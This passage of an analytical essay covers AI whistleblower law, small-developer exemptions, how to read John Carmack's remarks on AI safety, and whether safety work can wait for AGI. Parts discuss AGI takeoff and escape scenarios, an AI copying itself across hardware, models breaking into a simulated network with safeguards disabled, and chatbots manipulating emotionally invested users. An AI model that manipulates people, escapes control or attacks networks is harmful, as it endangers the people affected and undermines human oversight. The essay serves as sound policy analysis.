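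The dental engineer's problem would not qualify in any case, because SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. New York's general law would suit her better because it protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, and it covers many independent contractors.

EU whistleblower rules protect contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, and since August 2026 they have covered reports of AI Act violations. Only organisations with at least fifty workers generally have to set up an internal reporting channel. A worker at a twelve-person company may have no one to report to internally except the founder, but she can go directly to the authorities.

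These whistleblower laws all assume a working relationship in which someone could retaliate. The tool author has no job to lose, but if he publicly accuses a company of using his library dangerously, it can threaten him with a defamation suit, and these laws will probably not help him. The same is true of a user who finds a flaw, or a volunteer like Shambaugh who is targeted by someone else's agent.

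### Whether small developers should be exempt

Most compliance costs don't shrink with the company. A report that takes two people a month is trivial for a lab with thousands of staff but a serious burden for a team of twelve. If every open-source author had to write one, many would stop publishing. The public would also gain almost nothing from an assessment of the catastrophic risks of an AI booking agent. Computing power is also one of the few measures that a developer can estimate before training and a regulator can check afterwards.

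Lawsuits can burden small firms even when they win. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a sceptical commentary on the Garcia ruling, Goldman suggests that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope. He also says their lawyers may "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". That seems exaggerated for the largest companies, which can afford to settle, but it is more realistic for a startup that would spend its last year of funding on a legal defence.

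One argument against exemptions is that victims are no less injured when a small company is at fault. Size is also a poor guide to danger over time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, so a threshold of 10^26 operations will gradually exempt systems that would have alarmed the legislators who chose it. The threshold also does not account for what developers add after training, such as tools that let a modest model act on its own.

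Exempt small developers remain liable if they hurt someone, as defenders of exemptions often point out, but the threat of a lawsuit deters people only up to what they can lose. A startup with $2 million in the bank has little more financial reason to avoid a risk of $2 billion in damage than a risk of $2 million, since either would bankrupt it. Holding founders personally liable helps somewhat, though few of them could pay for a disaster either.

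These arguments support exempting small developers from paperwork much better than they support exempting them from liability. They also count against using revenue to decide who has the stricter duties. A revenue test makes sense for sparing a struggling business, but a company that can spend $140 million on one training run can afford a safety framework. New York's abandoned spending test handled that case better.

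Compulsory insurance could deal with part of the remaining problem, as it does for drivers. Victims of an insolvent startup would get some compensation, and an insurer might ask about the patient messages before the engineer's company launched its agent. Insurers could price that risk from ordinary accident claims, but they have no comparable record for AGI, so a founder's premium would depend largely on whose forecasts the insurer believed.

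## How to read a developer's public remarks on ethics and safety

Outsiders, such as insurers, have little to examine when they assess a founder's plans for AGI. A large lab publishes a safety framework and test results, and its former employees talk to journalists. A founder with a small team may have no written policy and no product, so outsiders rely on interviews, social media posts and jokes. They often get these second-hand, as one sentence without the surrounding conversation.

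In August 2022 John Carmack said of AI ethics, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I really stay away from any of those discussions". Within weeks an online magazine and a trade site had cited the sentence as evidence that he didn't care about the dangers of AI. The interview is public, so anyone can compare their reports with what he said.

### What Carmack told Lex Fridman

Fridman called his interview with Carmack the longest conversation he had ever recorded for his podcast. Most people checking a quotation from it will search a transcript, and at least one transcript in circulation was produced by software. It renders one of Carmack's phrases as "the AI ethnic sides of things" and doesn't mark who is speaking, so readers have to work that out from the content. The recording is a more reliable source when a single word matters.

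The remark came during a discussion of what a machine would need to be intelligent. Fridman had asked whether the fear of death might be necessary. Carmack doubted it, because the builders of a system control its reward signals, the feedback it gets on its performance during training, and could give it some other motive. Fridman then suggested that a system might need the ability to walk away. He said it bothered him when people treated AI systems as servants, because a system that was to become a being would have to make its own decisions, including the decision to leave someone who treated it badly.

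Carmack replied that it was disturbing to see people being mean to robots or to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. But many people also see humanity in toys and other objects, and he thought it might be more dangerous for them to become emotionally invested in early AI systems. One of the two men (probably Carmack, but the transcript is unclear) added that the AI could then manipulate them. Carmack said only after this exchange that he avoided discussing AI ethics or even thinking about it.

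Carmack then raised safety, which Fridman hadn't mentioned. He called work on it "just premature" and said that a certain class of people enjoy thinking about impractical things. He didn't expect a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days, weeks or months, so he thought there would be time for these debates once people knew "the shape of what we're debating". He acknowledged that others wanted to start early on principle, because societies are slow to agree on anything, and added, "maybe that's true". But he wouldn't put his own money into it yet. He thought the time to begin was when developers had a "learning disabled toddler", meaning a system with the general abilities of a very young and slow child.

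Fridman asked Carmack why he ruled out a fast takeoff, and Carmack gave hardware reasons, such as the years it takes to build a data centre. Whether those reasons justify waiting is a separate question from what he meant.

It isn't clear what Carmack meant by "those discussions." Fridman had been talking about respect for AI systems as beings, so Carmack may have meant only that. He may also have meant AI ethics as a whole, including fairness and consent. If he meant the whole field, the sentence wasn't quite accurate, because he had just given an ethical opinion, and a perceptive one. Two years later, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over her son's months of intimate conversations with its chatbots, a danger close to the one Carmack had described.

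### How Salon and others reported it

Later that month Salon published an opinion piece, probably by Otto Barten, arguing that a democratic society shouldn't leave human-level AI to technology executives. According to his Salon author page, Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. A writer with that job would know the subject well and also have a cause to promote.

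The piece introduces Carmack as a proponent of "hacker ethics" who had programmed children's games such as *Commander Keen*. This description is accurate but makes him sound less serious than he is. The hacker ethic is a tradition of sharing code and knowledge, so supporting it doesn't imply indifference to ethics. By 2022 he had also programmed *Doom* and *Quake*, run a rocket company and served as chief technology officer of Oculus, which makes virtual-reality headsets.

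The author next asks whether Carmack's company will build human-level AI with "the same regard for safety", apparently meaning the same as for the children's games. Instead of answering, the author quotes a tweet by Carmack, "AGI or bust, by way of Mad Science!" The author mentions that Carmack was replying to someone who had asked about the company's mission, but the placement still makes the tweet look like his reply to a question about safety.

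The piece then turns to Carmack's time at Facebook, where he had worked "side by side with Mark Zuckerberg". It lists terrible harms, including violence against minorities in India and Myanmar, and links them to the algorithms that choose what users see. Carmack worked on virtual reality, and by 2022 he was a consultant committed to one day a week. Employees can share responsibility for what their company does, but only if they contributed to it, and the piece offers no evidence that Carmack did.

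The author also accuses Carmack of showing "outright disdain" in the interview for anything that restricts technology or profit, and supports this with two quotations. The first is "Most people with a vision are slightly less effective." The closest remark came near the end of the interview, when Fridman asked about the meaning of life. Carmack replied that he didn't fret about it and that, in his experience, people who don't concentrate on what is in front of them tend to be less effective, although "vision matters to some people". So the quotation is a paraphrase that drops his qualification, and he wasn't talking about regulation or profit.

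Salon also wrote that people like Carmack are "simply not wired" to consider the big picture. Shortly before the question about the meaning of life, Carmack had told Fridman that he was drawn to problems such as AGI because they affect large parts of the world. A fair objection to his answer is that gradient descent improves whatever its designers choose to measure, so somebody has to think hard about what to measure. Readers can disagree with his view on those grounds without any theory about how he is wired.

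The second quotation, about ethics, is nearly word for word, but the author cut Carmack's reasons, his concession that the other side might be right, and when he thought the work should start. Someone who read only Salon would conclude that he never intended to think about safety, while a listener would conclude that he intended to do so much later than the author thinks wise.

EMARKETER's *Startup Keen Technologies raises $20M to advance controversial AGI*, a trade briefing, then repeated the sentence about ethics and attributed it "per Salon". The briefing cites the Fridman interview for a different remark, so its writer knew where to check the quotation but apparently didn't. The writer also contrasted "some technologists' cavalier attitude" with researchers who want AI companies to move more slowly. Somebody also posted a reworded copy of the Salon piece on a blog, changing even the quotations,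 so the tweet became "AGI or Bust, Through Mad Science!" A person looking for confirmation could therefore have found three pages that roughly agreed because they all relied on the Salon writer's choice of what to quote.

A reader on a forum about AI safety judged Carmack very differently, despite disagreeing with him on nearly every point. The reader thought his hardware argument overlooked ways around the obstacle, and that he was overconfident about how easily developers would solve safety problems once they knew what AGI looked like. But the reader's summary includes what Salon left out. It also notes that Carmack gave no probability or timescale for a takeoff, so he might have been ruling out one lasting two years or only one lasting two weeks. The reader found him well informed and hoped that he "might update pretty radically given suitable evidence".

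This reading is more useful to Carmack's opponents than Salon's is. If his position rests on a forecast, they can try to show him that the forecast is wrong, much as people argued Connor Leahy out of releasing his copy of GPT-2. Trying that would be pointless with someone incapable of considering the subject.

### The criticism that survives

Even with the full context, Salon's readers could reasonably dislike Carmack's stated decision not to spend any of his own money on safety yet. He told Fridman that he had signed a term sheet, the outline of an investment deal, that same week, so he was a founder about to spend other people's money on building AGI.

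Carmack's condition for starting the discussion was vague, too. He didn't describe how a learning-disabled toddler would behave as software, and he would decide whether his company had built one. Even then, he said only that people should "start talking", which doesn't commit anyone to testing a system or switching it off. The condition still matters because Keen Technologies remained Carmack's company in July 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported the departure of its best-known researcher in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

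The comment about people who enjoy impractical thinking was a guess at their motives. The guess may be true of some of them, but someone who enjoys thinking about remote dangers can still be right about one.

Carmack's attitude to safety is also in some tension with his reasons for working on AGI. Willison's *4 posts tagged “john-carmack”* reproduces the 2019 post announcing his plan. He thought AGI was "enormously valuable" and that he had a "non-negligible chance" of making a difference, so he should work on it "by a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic". In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. However little you trust him, a large enough reward seems to make handing it over worthwhile. Philosophers usually tell the story as a warning against such reasoning, and Carmack was presumably half joking. But in 2022 he still called his company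 a low-probability, long-term bet. Someone who accepts long odds for a huge benefit needs a reason to ignore a small chance of a huge disaster. Carmack's reason would presumably be that early work can make progress on AGI but not on safety. He would have to defend that claim, and readers of the quotation in Salon had no hint that it was the point at issue.

He also mentioned a danger that needs attention before AI reaches the level of a toddler. He expected the essential code for AGI to run to tens of thousands of lines and fit on a thumb drive, which anyone could steal. He pointed out that the thief would still need a data centre and a way to train the system. But a founder who believes this should decide from the first day who can copy the code.

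Salon's main argument, that the public should have a say over AGI, doesn't depend on Carmack either. It would be just as strong if every founder were thoughtful and polite.

### Questions to ask about a remark

The first step is to find out what the speaker was responding to. An answer about the meaning of life is poor evidence of the speaker's views on regulation. Fridman hadn't asked about safety, so Carmack's comments on it were unprepared, which makes them more candid but less precise than a written policy.

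It also helps to decide whether a remark is a forecast, a preference, a promise or a joke, because the speaker is accountable for something different in each case. Events can refute a forecast but not a preference, though a preference can be selfish or unwise. Only a promise can be broken. Carmack made a forecast when he ruled out a fast takeoff, and expressed a preference when he said he stayed away from discussions of ethics. His remark about the toddler sounds like a promise but is closer to advice, since he said what "we" should do and didn't mention his company.

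Conditions and hedges are worth checking separately because they are usually the first words cut when someone shortens a quotation. Dropping "yet" from "I don't think it's a problem yet", for example, changes the claim. A reader can then ask whether the person reporting the remark heard or read the original, and what the speaker would lose if the remark were false.

Carmack's tweet about mad science is the easiest to assess. He was answering a question about his company's mission, and "by way of Mad Science" was a joke that fits the company's name, which it shares with *Commander Keen*, a game about a boy genius who builds his own spaceship. "AGI or bust" is more informative, because he told Fridman much the same thing in earnest.

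A decent way to interpret a joke is to check whether the speaker has expressed the same view seriously. In 2015 Sam Altman said that AI would probably destroy the world, but that there would be "great companies" first. Capital Brief, a business news site, calls the remark ill-advised if it was a joke. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who has compiled technology executives' statements about the dangers of AI, also quotes a blog post from February of that year in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". So the first half of his joke reflected a real opinion. Salon's author cites no serious statement by Carmack in favour of recklessness, and without one the tweet is weak evidence of it. Still, it is understandable that strangers worry when a founder answers a question about his mission with a joke about mad science.

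### Jobs, layoffs and gifts

In April 2025 Microsoft demonstrated an AI-generated imitation of *Quake II*, one of Carmack's old games. An X user named Quake Dad called it "disgusting" and argued that fully generated games would leave fewer jobs for developers. Carmack replied that the critic had misunderstood the demo. He also responded to the worry about jobs, writing that he had assembled the machine code for his first games by hand and that better software had since made that skill irrelevant.

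He called it "an open question" whether there would be more or fewer jobs. Game development could become like farming, where a tiny fraction of the old workforce now feeds everyone, or like social media, where people have built businesses of many sizes. He was confident only that refusing to use power tools because they take people's jobs "is not a winning strategy".

A friendly report can simplify a remark almost as much as a hostile one. Techdirt's *John Carmack*, a sympathetic blog post, quotes the hedge in full, but its headline has Carmack telling people to "Calm Down", although his farming example would not calm many game developers. The writer also calls the threat to jobs a temporary concern and concludes that "We have no choice but to progress", neither of which Carmack had written.

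The farming example also makes Carmack's post more believable, because it weakened his own side of the argument. Tim Sweeney of Epic Games predicted in the same discussion that competition would tend to create more jobs. He may be right, but the head of a games company would have reason to say so either way. Carmack's critics can fairly object that a "winning strategy" is only a strategy that works. His post doesn't consider what employers owe to people whose skills have lost their value.

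In July 2026 Carmack commented on layoffs at id Software, the studio he had co-founded, which Microsoft then owned. He was saddened but couldn't "muster anger or outrage", because games have to succeed and "not just be beloved". The post was about revenue, so even alongside his line about power tools, it doesn't show that he is indifferent to AI taking programmers' jobs. He admitted that he had no access to Microsoft's books and wrote only "I suspect" that the studio was a marginal business. Parreno (2026) quotes all of this correctly in *id Software Co-Founder John Carmack Believes The Studio Became A "Marginal Business"*, but the headline presents the suspicion as a belief.

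Carmack's remarks in March 2026 about AI companies training their models on open-source code mostly expressed a preference. He described the source code of his old games as a gift and didn't much mind what people did with it, but he can't speak for other authors. Programmers who discussed the post pointed out that he had sold the games before he gave away the code, and that he presumably needs money less than most of them do. He also runs an AI company, which gives him some interest in permissive rules. Many open-source authors publish their work hoping to sell something related, such as support or a paid version. They see companies profiting from models trained on code that has earned its authors nothing. The agent library's author might be as generous as Carmack, or he might want the credit that his licence asks for.

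GRYOnline.pl's *John Carmack staje w obronie AI* ("John Carmack comes to the defence of AI") reports Carmack's view that group dynamics and economic fears drive most opposition to AI, and that people have reacted in similar ways to new tools for centuries. This is a Polish summary of an English speaker, so his own wording may have been milder. If the summary is right, he was again explaining his critics' psychology, as he had when he told Fridman that some people enjoy impractical thinking. He has done this often enough that it is reasonable to criticize him for it. People who fear for their income are making a prediction that he had himself called an open question in 2025.

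### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. "We take safety seriously" is an example, since careless founders can say it as easily as careful ones. A costly signal requires a sacrifice that someone who didn't mean it would avoid.

Suppose that being believed is worth B to a founder, and that a certain signal costs a sincere founder c₁ and an insincere one c₂. The signal separates them if

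c₁ < B < c₂.

A founder might promise, for example, to stop if a system fails a safety test. That promise is easy to make whether or not the founder intends to keep it. The founder could also sign a contract that lets an outside tester block the release. A founder who would have stopped anyway gives up little by signing, but one who planned to ignore a bad result could lose the product.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all founders are sincere about safety. If 90% of the sincere founders and 80% of the others announce that safety comes first, the announcement raises the chance that a given founder is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If 60% of the sincere founders and 10% of the others would sign the contract, a signature raises that chance from 50% to 86%. A refusal lowers it to about 31%, so many founders who refuse to sign are still sincere.

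Small companies may be unable to pay an outside tester, so signals that cost money favour rich companies, whatever their intentions. A small team can instead commit to something precise, such as a named test, a pass mark and a publication date for the result. This costs almost nothing if the founder follows through, but breaking the commitment is embarrassing or even legally risky.

Even a remark that is easy to make is some evidence of what a developer thinks, since most people don't lie without a reason. Carmack could easily have told Fridman that he cared deeply about safety. He gave an unflattering answer instead and got bad publicity for it, so he very probably meant it, although he may have expected little criticism because many engineers would have agreed with him. But his honesty is evidence only of what he thought, and a sincere founder can still be wrong.

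Carmack told Fridman that he could spend a million dollars a year on research for the rest of his life without noticing, and that this freedom let him meander. To keep himself focused, he had bought a computer for a quarter of a million dollars, so that it would "mock" him whenever it stood idle. He was also taking investors' money, partly because he has "an overactive sense of responsibility about other people's money". These costly commitments signalled that he was serious about building AGI. He described no similar commitment for safety, although he could easily have written down what the toddler stage would look like and asked his investors to hold him to it.

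### The claim that talk of danger is marketing

If Carmack's dismissal of the danger was believable because it was unflattering, warnings of danger might seem less believable. Many critics regard them as advertising, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound impressive. An executive who asks for regulation also appears responsible, and may get rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

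The critics have often had in mind a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others had signed it. An article in The Atlantic called the industry's requests for regulation a "charade" with a long history. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that he would welcome "the right regulation", and Meta then did little about misinformation. In early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried asked for clear rules on cryptocurrency, and by the end of the year he had been arrested for fraud.

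These cases show that a developer can ask for regulation without committing to anything. They are much weaker evidence about warnings, because neither man told Congress that his product might kill everyone. The signatories also included people with no AI company to promote, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers.

Capital Brief argues that the executives can't expect applause for choosing to put their own products in the same sentence as nuclear war. A warning that turns the public against a company is more likely to be sincere, because it hurts the company. But this holds only if the speaker foresaw the backlash, and in 2023 the executives may have expected admiration.

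In Lovely's compilation, the companies with the most AI to sell generally played down fears about it. If frightening people helped to sell AI, they should have been doing the opposite. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos thought the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". When a journalist pressed Jensen Huang of Nvidia, he replied, "All it's doing is processing data". Exceptions included Sundar Pichai of Google, who said the downside was that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

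Lovely found that the heads of the specialised labs talked less about catastrophe as their companies grew. In January 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". By November he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in his 2024 essay on the future of AI the only danger he named was disruption to jobs. In October 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. Thirteen months later he declined to give a figure and said that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". This timing suggests that the warnings were not advertising, since both men stopped giving them when they had more to sell.

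Some of these quotations need to be read as carefully as Carmack's. Altman said "lights out" in answer to a question about the worst case, not as a forecast, and Nadella had said a few months earlier that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. Lovely also started out sceptical of the marketing theory, and the compilation ends in December 2024. But the overall pattern is clear enough to rule out the simple version of the charge, which is that talk of doom helps sell AI and everyone in the industry knows it.

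A subtler version, which is harder to dismiss, is that the early warnings and the later reassurance could both be marketing, aimed at different people. A young lab needs investors and talented recruits, who may want to work on the most important technology in history, while a mature company needs to keep customers and regulators calm. But this theory fits almost anything an executive might say. Carmack was raising money in 2022, when by this account he should have been emphasizing the danger. He called such concern premature instead, and a cynic could explain that as marketing too.

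The theory can be tested only against statements that didn't serve the speaker's interests at the time. Altman's blog post of February 2015 is fairly good evidence that he was sincere, because he published it nearly a year before OpenAI existed. David Krueger, an AI researcher who also fears a catastrophe, told Canada's parliament that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to "hype up their product", according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. But he thought they were mainly desperate, because they believed they were a few years from building something that scared them. He said they hoped some intervention would end the race but generally thought this was impossible, which Krueger considers a mistake.

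Elon Musk's remarks are the hardest to interpret. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That same month he incorporated an AI company, xAI, which he announced in July. The obvious suspicion is that he wanted his competitors to pause while he caught up.

Musk's record makes this less certain. Lovely quotes Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which describes a dinner years earlier where Zuckerberg and his researchers tried to talk Musk out of his fears. Musk insisted that he believed AI was dangerous, though nobody present could quite tell whether he meant it. In the Fridman interview, months before xAI existed, Carmack apparently thought Musk was sincere and sensed some fatalism in him. Wanting everyone to stop is consistent with preferring to compete if others won't.

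Musk would have signed the letter under either of these explanations, so his signature doesn't help decide between them. The letter wasn't binding, and a company with no model near GPT-4 could have followed it for six months without changing its plans. He could have sent a much stronger signal by publicly promising that xAI would train nothing above that level until its competitors agreed on safety rules. That promise would have required little more of him than he was asking of everyone else if he was sincere, but it would have defeated the purpose if he only wanted time to catch up.

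## Whether safety work can wait until AGI is closer

When Carmack told Fridman in 2022 that safety work was premature, he gave reasons, and many engineers would accept them. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. There will be no fast takeoff.
2. Nobody yet knows what form AGI will take.
3. Safety work achieves little until people know the form.
4. Once early signs of AGI appear, there will be enough time to do the work.
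5. So the duty to begin starts when those signs appear.

The early sign was his "learning disabled toddler", a system that could enjoy a favourite TV show and video game and learn in a recognisably human way. He thought there was a 55 or 60% chance of one appearing somewhere by about 2030.

The argument depends mostly on there being enough time. Let G be the gap between the first signs and serious danger, and L the time that the safety work takes. Waiting is safe only if

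G > L.

Carmack offered the absence of a fast takeoff as a reason to think that G, the time AI takes to go from toddler level to adult level, is long. But a takeoff starts at roughly human level, so AI might go from toddler to adult in only a year and then take decades to become superhuman.

Carmack expected the toddler-level AI to develop quickly. Once it existed, he told Fridman, developers could put "an army of engineers", cognitive scientists and education specialists to work on it. They could undo a lesson that went badly, or try two lessons on two copies. He thought AGI would then be "a done deal". He therefore proposed to start talking about safety just when he expected everyone's work on capability to speed up.

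### Data centres and takeoff

Carmack argued against a fast takeoff by pointing to hardware limits. He expected the first AGI to need thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. In 2022 it was hard to rent even one thousand at once, and a new data centre takes years to build. He also expected early systems to be so closely fitted to one kind of chip and network that they couldn't run elsewhere. He argued that an AI couldn't take over the internet in an instant because no program, however intelligent, can open network connections above a certain rate. When Fridman asked about the world's billions of smartphones, Carmack replied that an AGI spread over a million phones might run at a thousandth of its normal speed because the phones would exchange data so slowly.

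These are good reasons to doubt that an AGI could copy itself around the world in an afternoon. But the reader on the AI safety forum who hoped Carmack would change his mind pointed out that an AGI might not need to copy itself, since it could write or train different systems for whatever hardware was available. The reader conceded that if progress was smooth, the first AGI probably couldn't do this, though it might wait until it could.

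The point about data centres has held up least well. In 2024 Musk's xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Carmack guessed that the thousands of GPUs needed for one AGI might run 128 copies of it at once. If "thousands" means 5,000, xAI's cluster could have run about 2,500 copies as soon as somebody worked out how to build one.

A takeoff might not need new hardware. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel, 2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil describes a "software-only singularity", in which the stock of chips stays fixed but AI systems find ways to use it more efficiently for AI research. This produces better systems, which find further improvements, and the loop might produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Carmack's hardware reasons don't address this possibility, even though he defined AGI as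 a remote worker that could do anything people do through a computer, which includes most AI research.

The clearest measurement of such a loop is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores that was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next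 year.

Ten years of progress in six months would be twenty times the old pace, so a doubling falls well short of a fast takeoff. The estimate also depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR's assessment therefore doesn't refute Carmack's forecast, but it does undermine his main reason for it, because the speed-up in research didn't depend on building more data centres first.

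Informed people still disagree about how fast AI will advance. Erdil gives a software-only singularity a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50%. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. These forecasters read the same reports and argue with one another, so their estimates aren't independent.

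Erdil's estimate is the most useful of these for testing Carmack's argument, because he is the sceptic. He thinks it is too early to pause AI development, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Yet even his 10 to 20% chance of a fast takeoff is far too high for anyone to state flatly that there won't be one. It is defensible to say that a fast takeoff is unlikely, but that is a poor reason to put off all preparation. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the world already needs a plan.

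### Six missing ideas

Carmack told Fridman that fewer than six important insights probably separated current AI from AGI, and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. The forum reader found this hard to reconcile with smooth progress. If the system does nothing impressive until the last insight makes it work, there may be little warning.

In Carmack's defense, one could reply that developers still have to turn an idea on an envelope into a trained system. Reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024 and work through a problem in writing before they answer, give some idea of how long that takes. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability. On three, the data best fit a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. The fourth showed no acceleration. Developers made several related changes in the same few months, so nobody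 can credit the whole effect to one idea. But the results suggest that a new method can raise both AI capability and its rate of improvement, over months rather than overnight.

AI may also shorten the search for ideas. Carmack suspected that early versions of all the missing steps were "already buried" in published research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports a researcher's argument that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind most language models, two years earlier by combining known ideas. Patel thinks current AI is unusually good at this kind of combination because it is persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring fields. If he and Carmack are both right, the remaining insights could arrive close together. Carmack's view of how people will discover AGI therefore makes a sudden advance more likely than he allowed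 when discussing takeoff.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Carmack's claim that early safety work achieves little has a respectable precedent in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which describes a dilemma in governing new technology. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an official British inquiry in the early days of the motor car judged that the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

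People who worry about AGI too early may worry about the wrong problems. Another reader on the forum defended Carmack on these grounds, arguing that if he raised a childlike AGI in virtual reality within five years, safety researchers should throw out most of their existing work and study how to make that kind of system safe.

The other half of the dilemma is that people lose control while they wait to learn more, and this happens quickly in a startup. A founder working alone can immediately decide that nobody may copy the code without a second person's approval. Once the company has fifty employees and three sets of investors, negotiating the same rule takes weeks, and several people will already have copies.

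Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that they could easily reverse and to keep looking for signs that they were wrong, rather than wait or try harder to predict. An AGI founder can follow this advice without knowing what AGI will look like, by saving every version of the system, logging what each one does, keeping training machines off the internet, and deciding who can stop an experiment. Carmack wanted to be able to roll back a system's education anyway, so some of this would take him almost no extra work.

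Other safety work depends on the system's design. A technique for interpreting one kind of network may be useless for another. But even technical work can be useful for later systems that its inventors didn't have in mind. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. In 2017 he and his colleagues tried it on Atari games and simulated robots. Five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, a very different kind of system.

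The method made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved, so critics can fairly say that it also sped up the race to build them. It also did not solve the larger problem of controlling a superintelligence. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of doing that, and he hopes that AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. This gives Carmack's side another reason to wait, since a researcher with such help might do in a week what now takes a year. But people would have to trust the systems helping them, so researchers need to learn beforehand how to check whether that trust is justified.

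The first forum reader thought Carmack was overconfident about safety because engineers have made many narrow systems safe without learning how to make a general one pursue exactly what they intend. A program that plays one Atari game can maximise the score, but a general assistant has no score, and any simple substitute will leave out things people care about.

Carmack already saw the choice of reward as an engineering problem. He criticised Gato, a DeepMind system that played many Atari games, because its training had relied on a hand-written reward for each game. He told Fridman that an AGI would need a master reward above all the particular ones, and that finding it might be among the half-dozen missing insights. So he already planned to work on one of the main questions in AI safety, which is what goal a general system should be given. That question can't be premature for someone who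 is trying to answer it, and the only choice is whether to consider what happens if the answer is slightly wrong.

### Danger before the toddler

Carmack's trigger assumes that AI will develop in roughly the same order as a child, with general learning first and dangerous skills much later. Current models have not followed that order. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but can't do his video editor's job.

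Hacking is the most worrying example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated computer networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed an attack on a small, weakly defended range for the first time. It then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

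GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). A real attack on a well-run company would be harder, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Still, a model that can break into a company's network can be dangerous well before AGI.

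Taking fifteen hours to hack one network is consistent with Carmack's point that hacking ability isn't enough to take over the world in an instant. But slower attacks can still be dangerous, particularly when an attacker can run many copies of the AI.

Carmack could fairly answer that he was talking about the safety of AGI, and that he always expected narrow systems to become powerful and valuable. But then his claim that safety work is premature covers much less. A founder who accepts it still has no excuse for neglecting the dangers of a system that hasn't yet reached the toddler stage, or may never reach it.

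The models in the AISI test solved the range the first time they tried, even though the institute's staff measure these abilities for a living and had designed it to be difficult. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A founder who expects to notice early signs with years to spare is assuming better foresight than the institute's staff had.

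### Whether the evidence applies to a different design

Almost all of this evidence comes from language models, and Carmack was pursuing a different approach. He admired the existing systems but thought they were "not close to a being", because they turned an input into an output and did not keep learning. He wanted a system that learned continuously, in real time, from something like a live video feed.

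Some of the recent acceleration probably wouldn't help with a system that learns from watching a screen. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did, mainly because researchers had learned to filter text and generate more of it. A system that learns from a screen gains little from those methods. A small company also can't run as many experiments as Anthropic, so METR's factor of two is very weak evidence of how fast it will improve.

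On the other hand, a founder with an unusual design can use the same coding models as everyone else, and those models can write and debug experiments regardless of which theory of intelligence they test. METR's evidence suggests that this help can be substantial, at least for well-specified tasks.

Carmack's own account of the industry suggests that the period after a breakthrough would be even shorter. He complained to Fridman that the big companies follow one another, and that each can reproduce another's work "given a month or two" after an announcement. Suppose a small company demonstrates a convincing toddler-level AI in 2028. Within months, much larger companies could be training their own versions, with enormous data centres already running and AI systems doing part of the research. Even if the founder then wanted to spend three years on safety, those companies would not have to wait.

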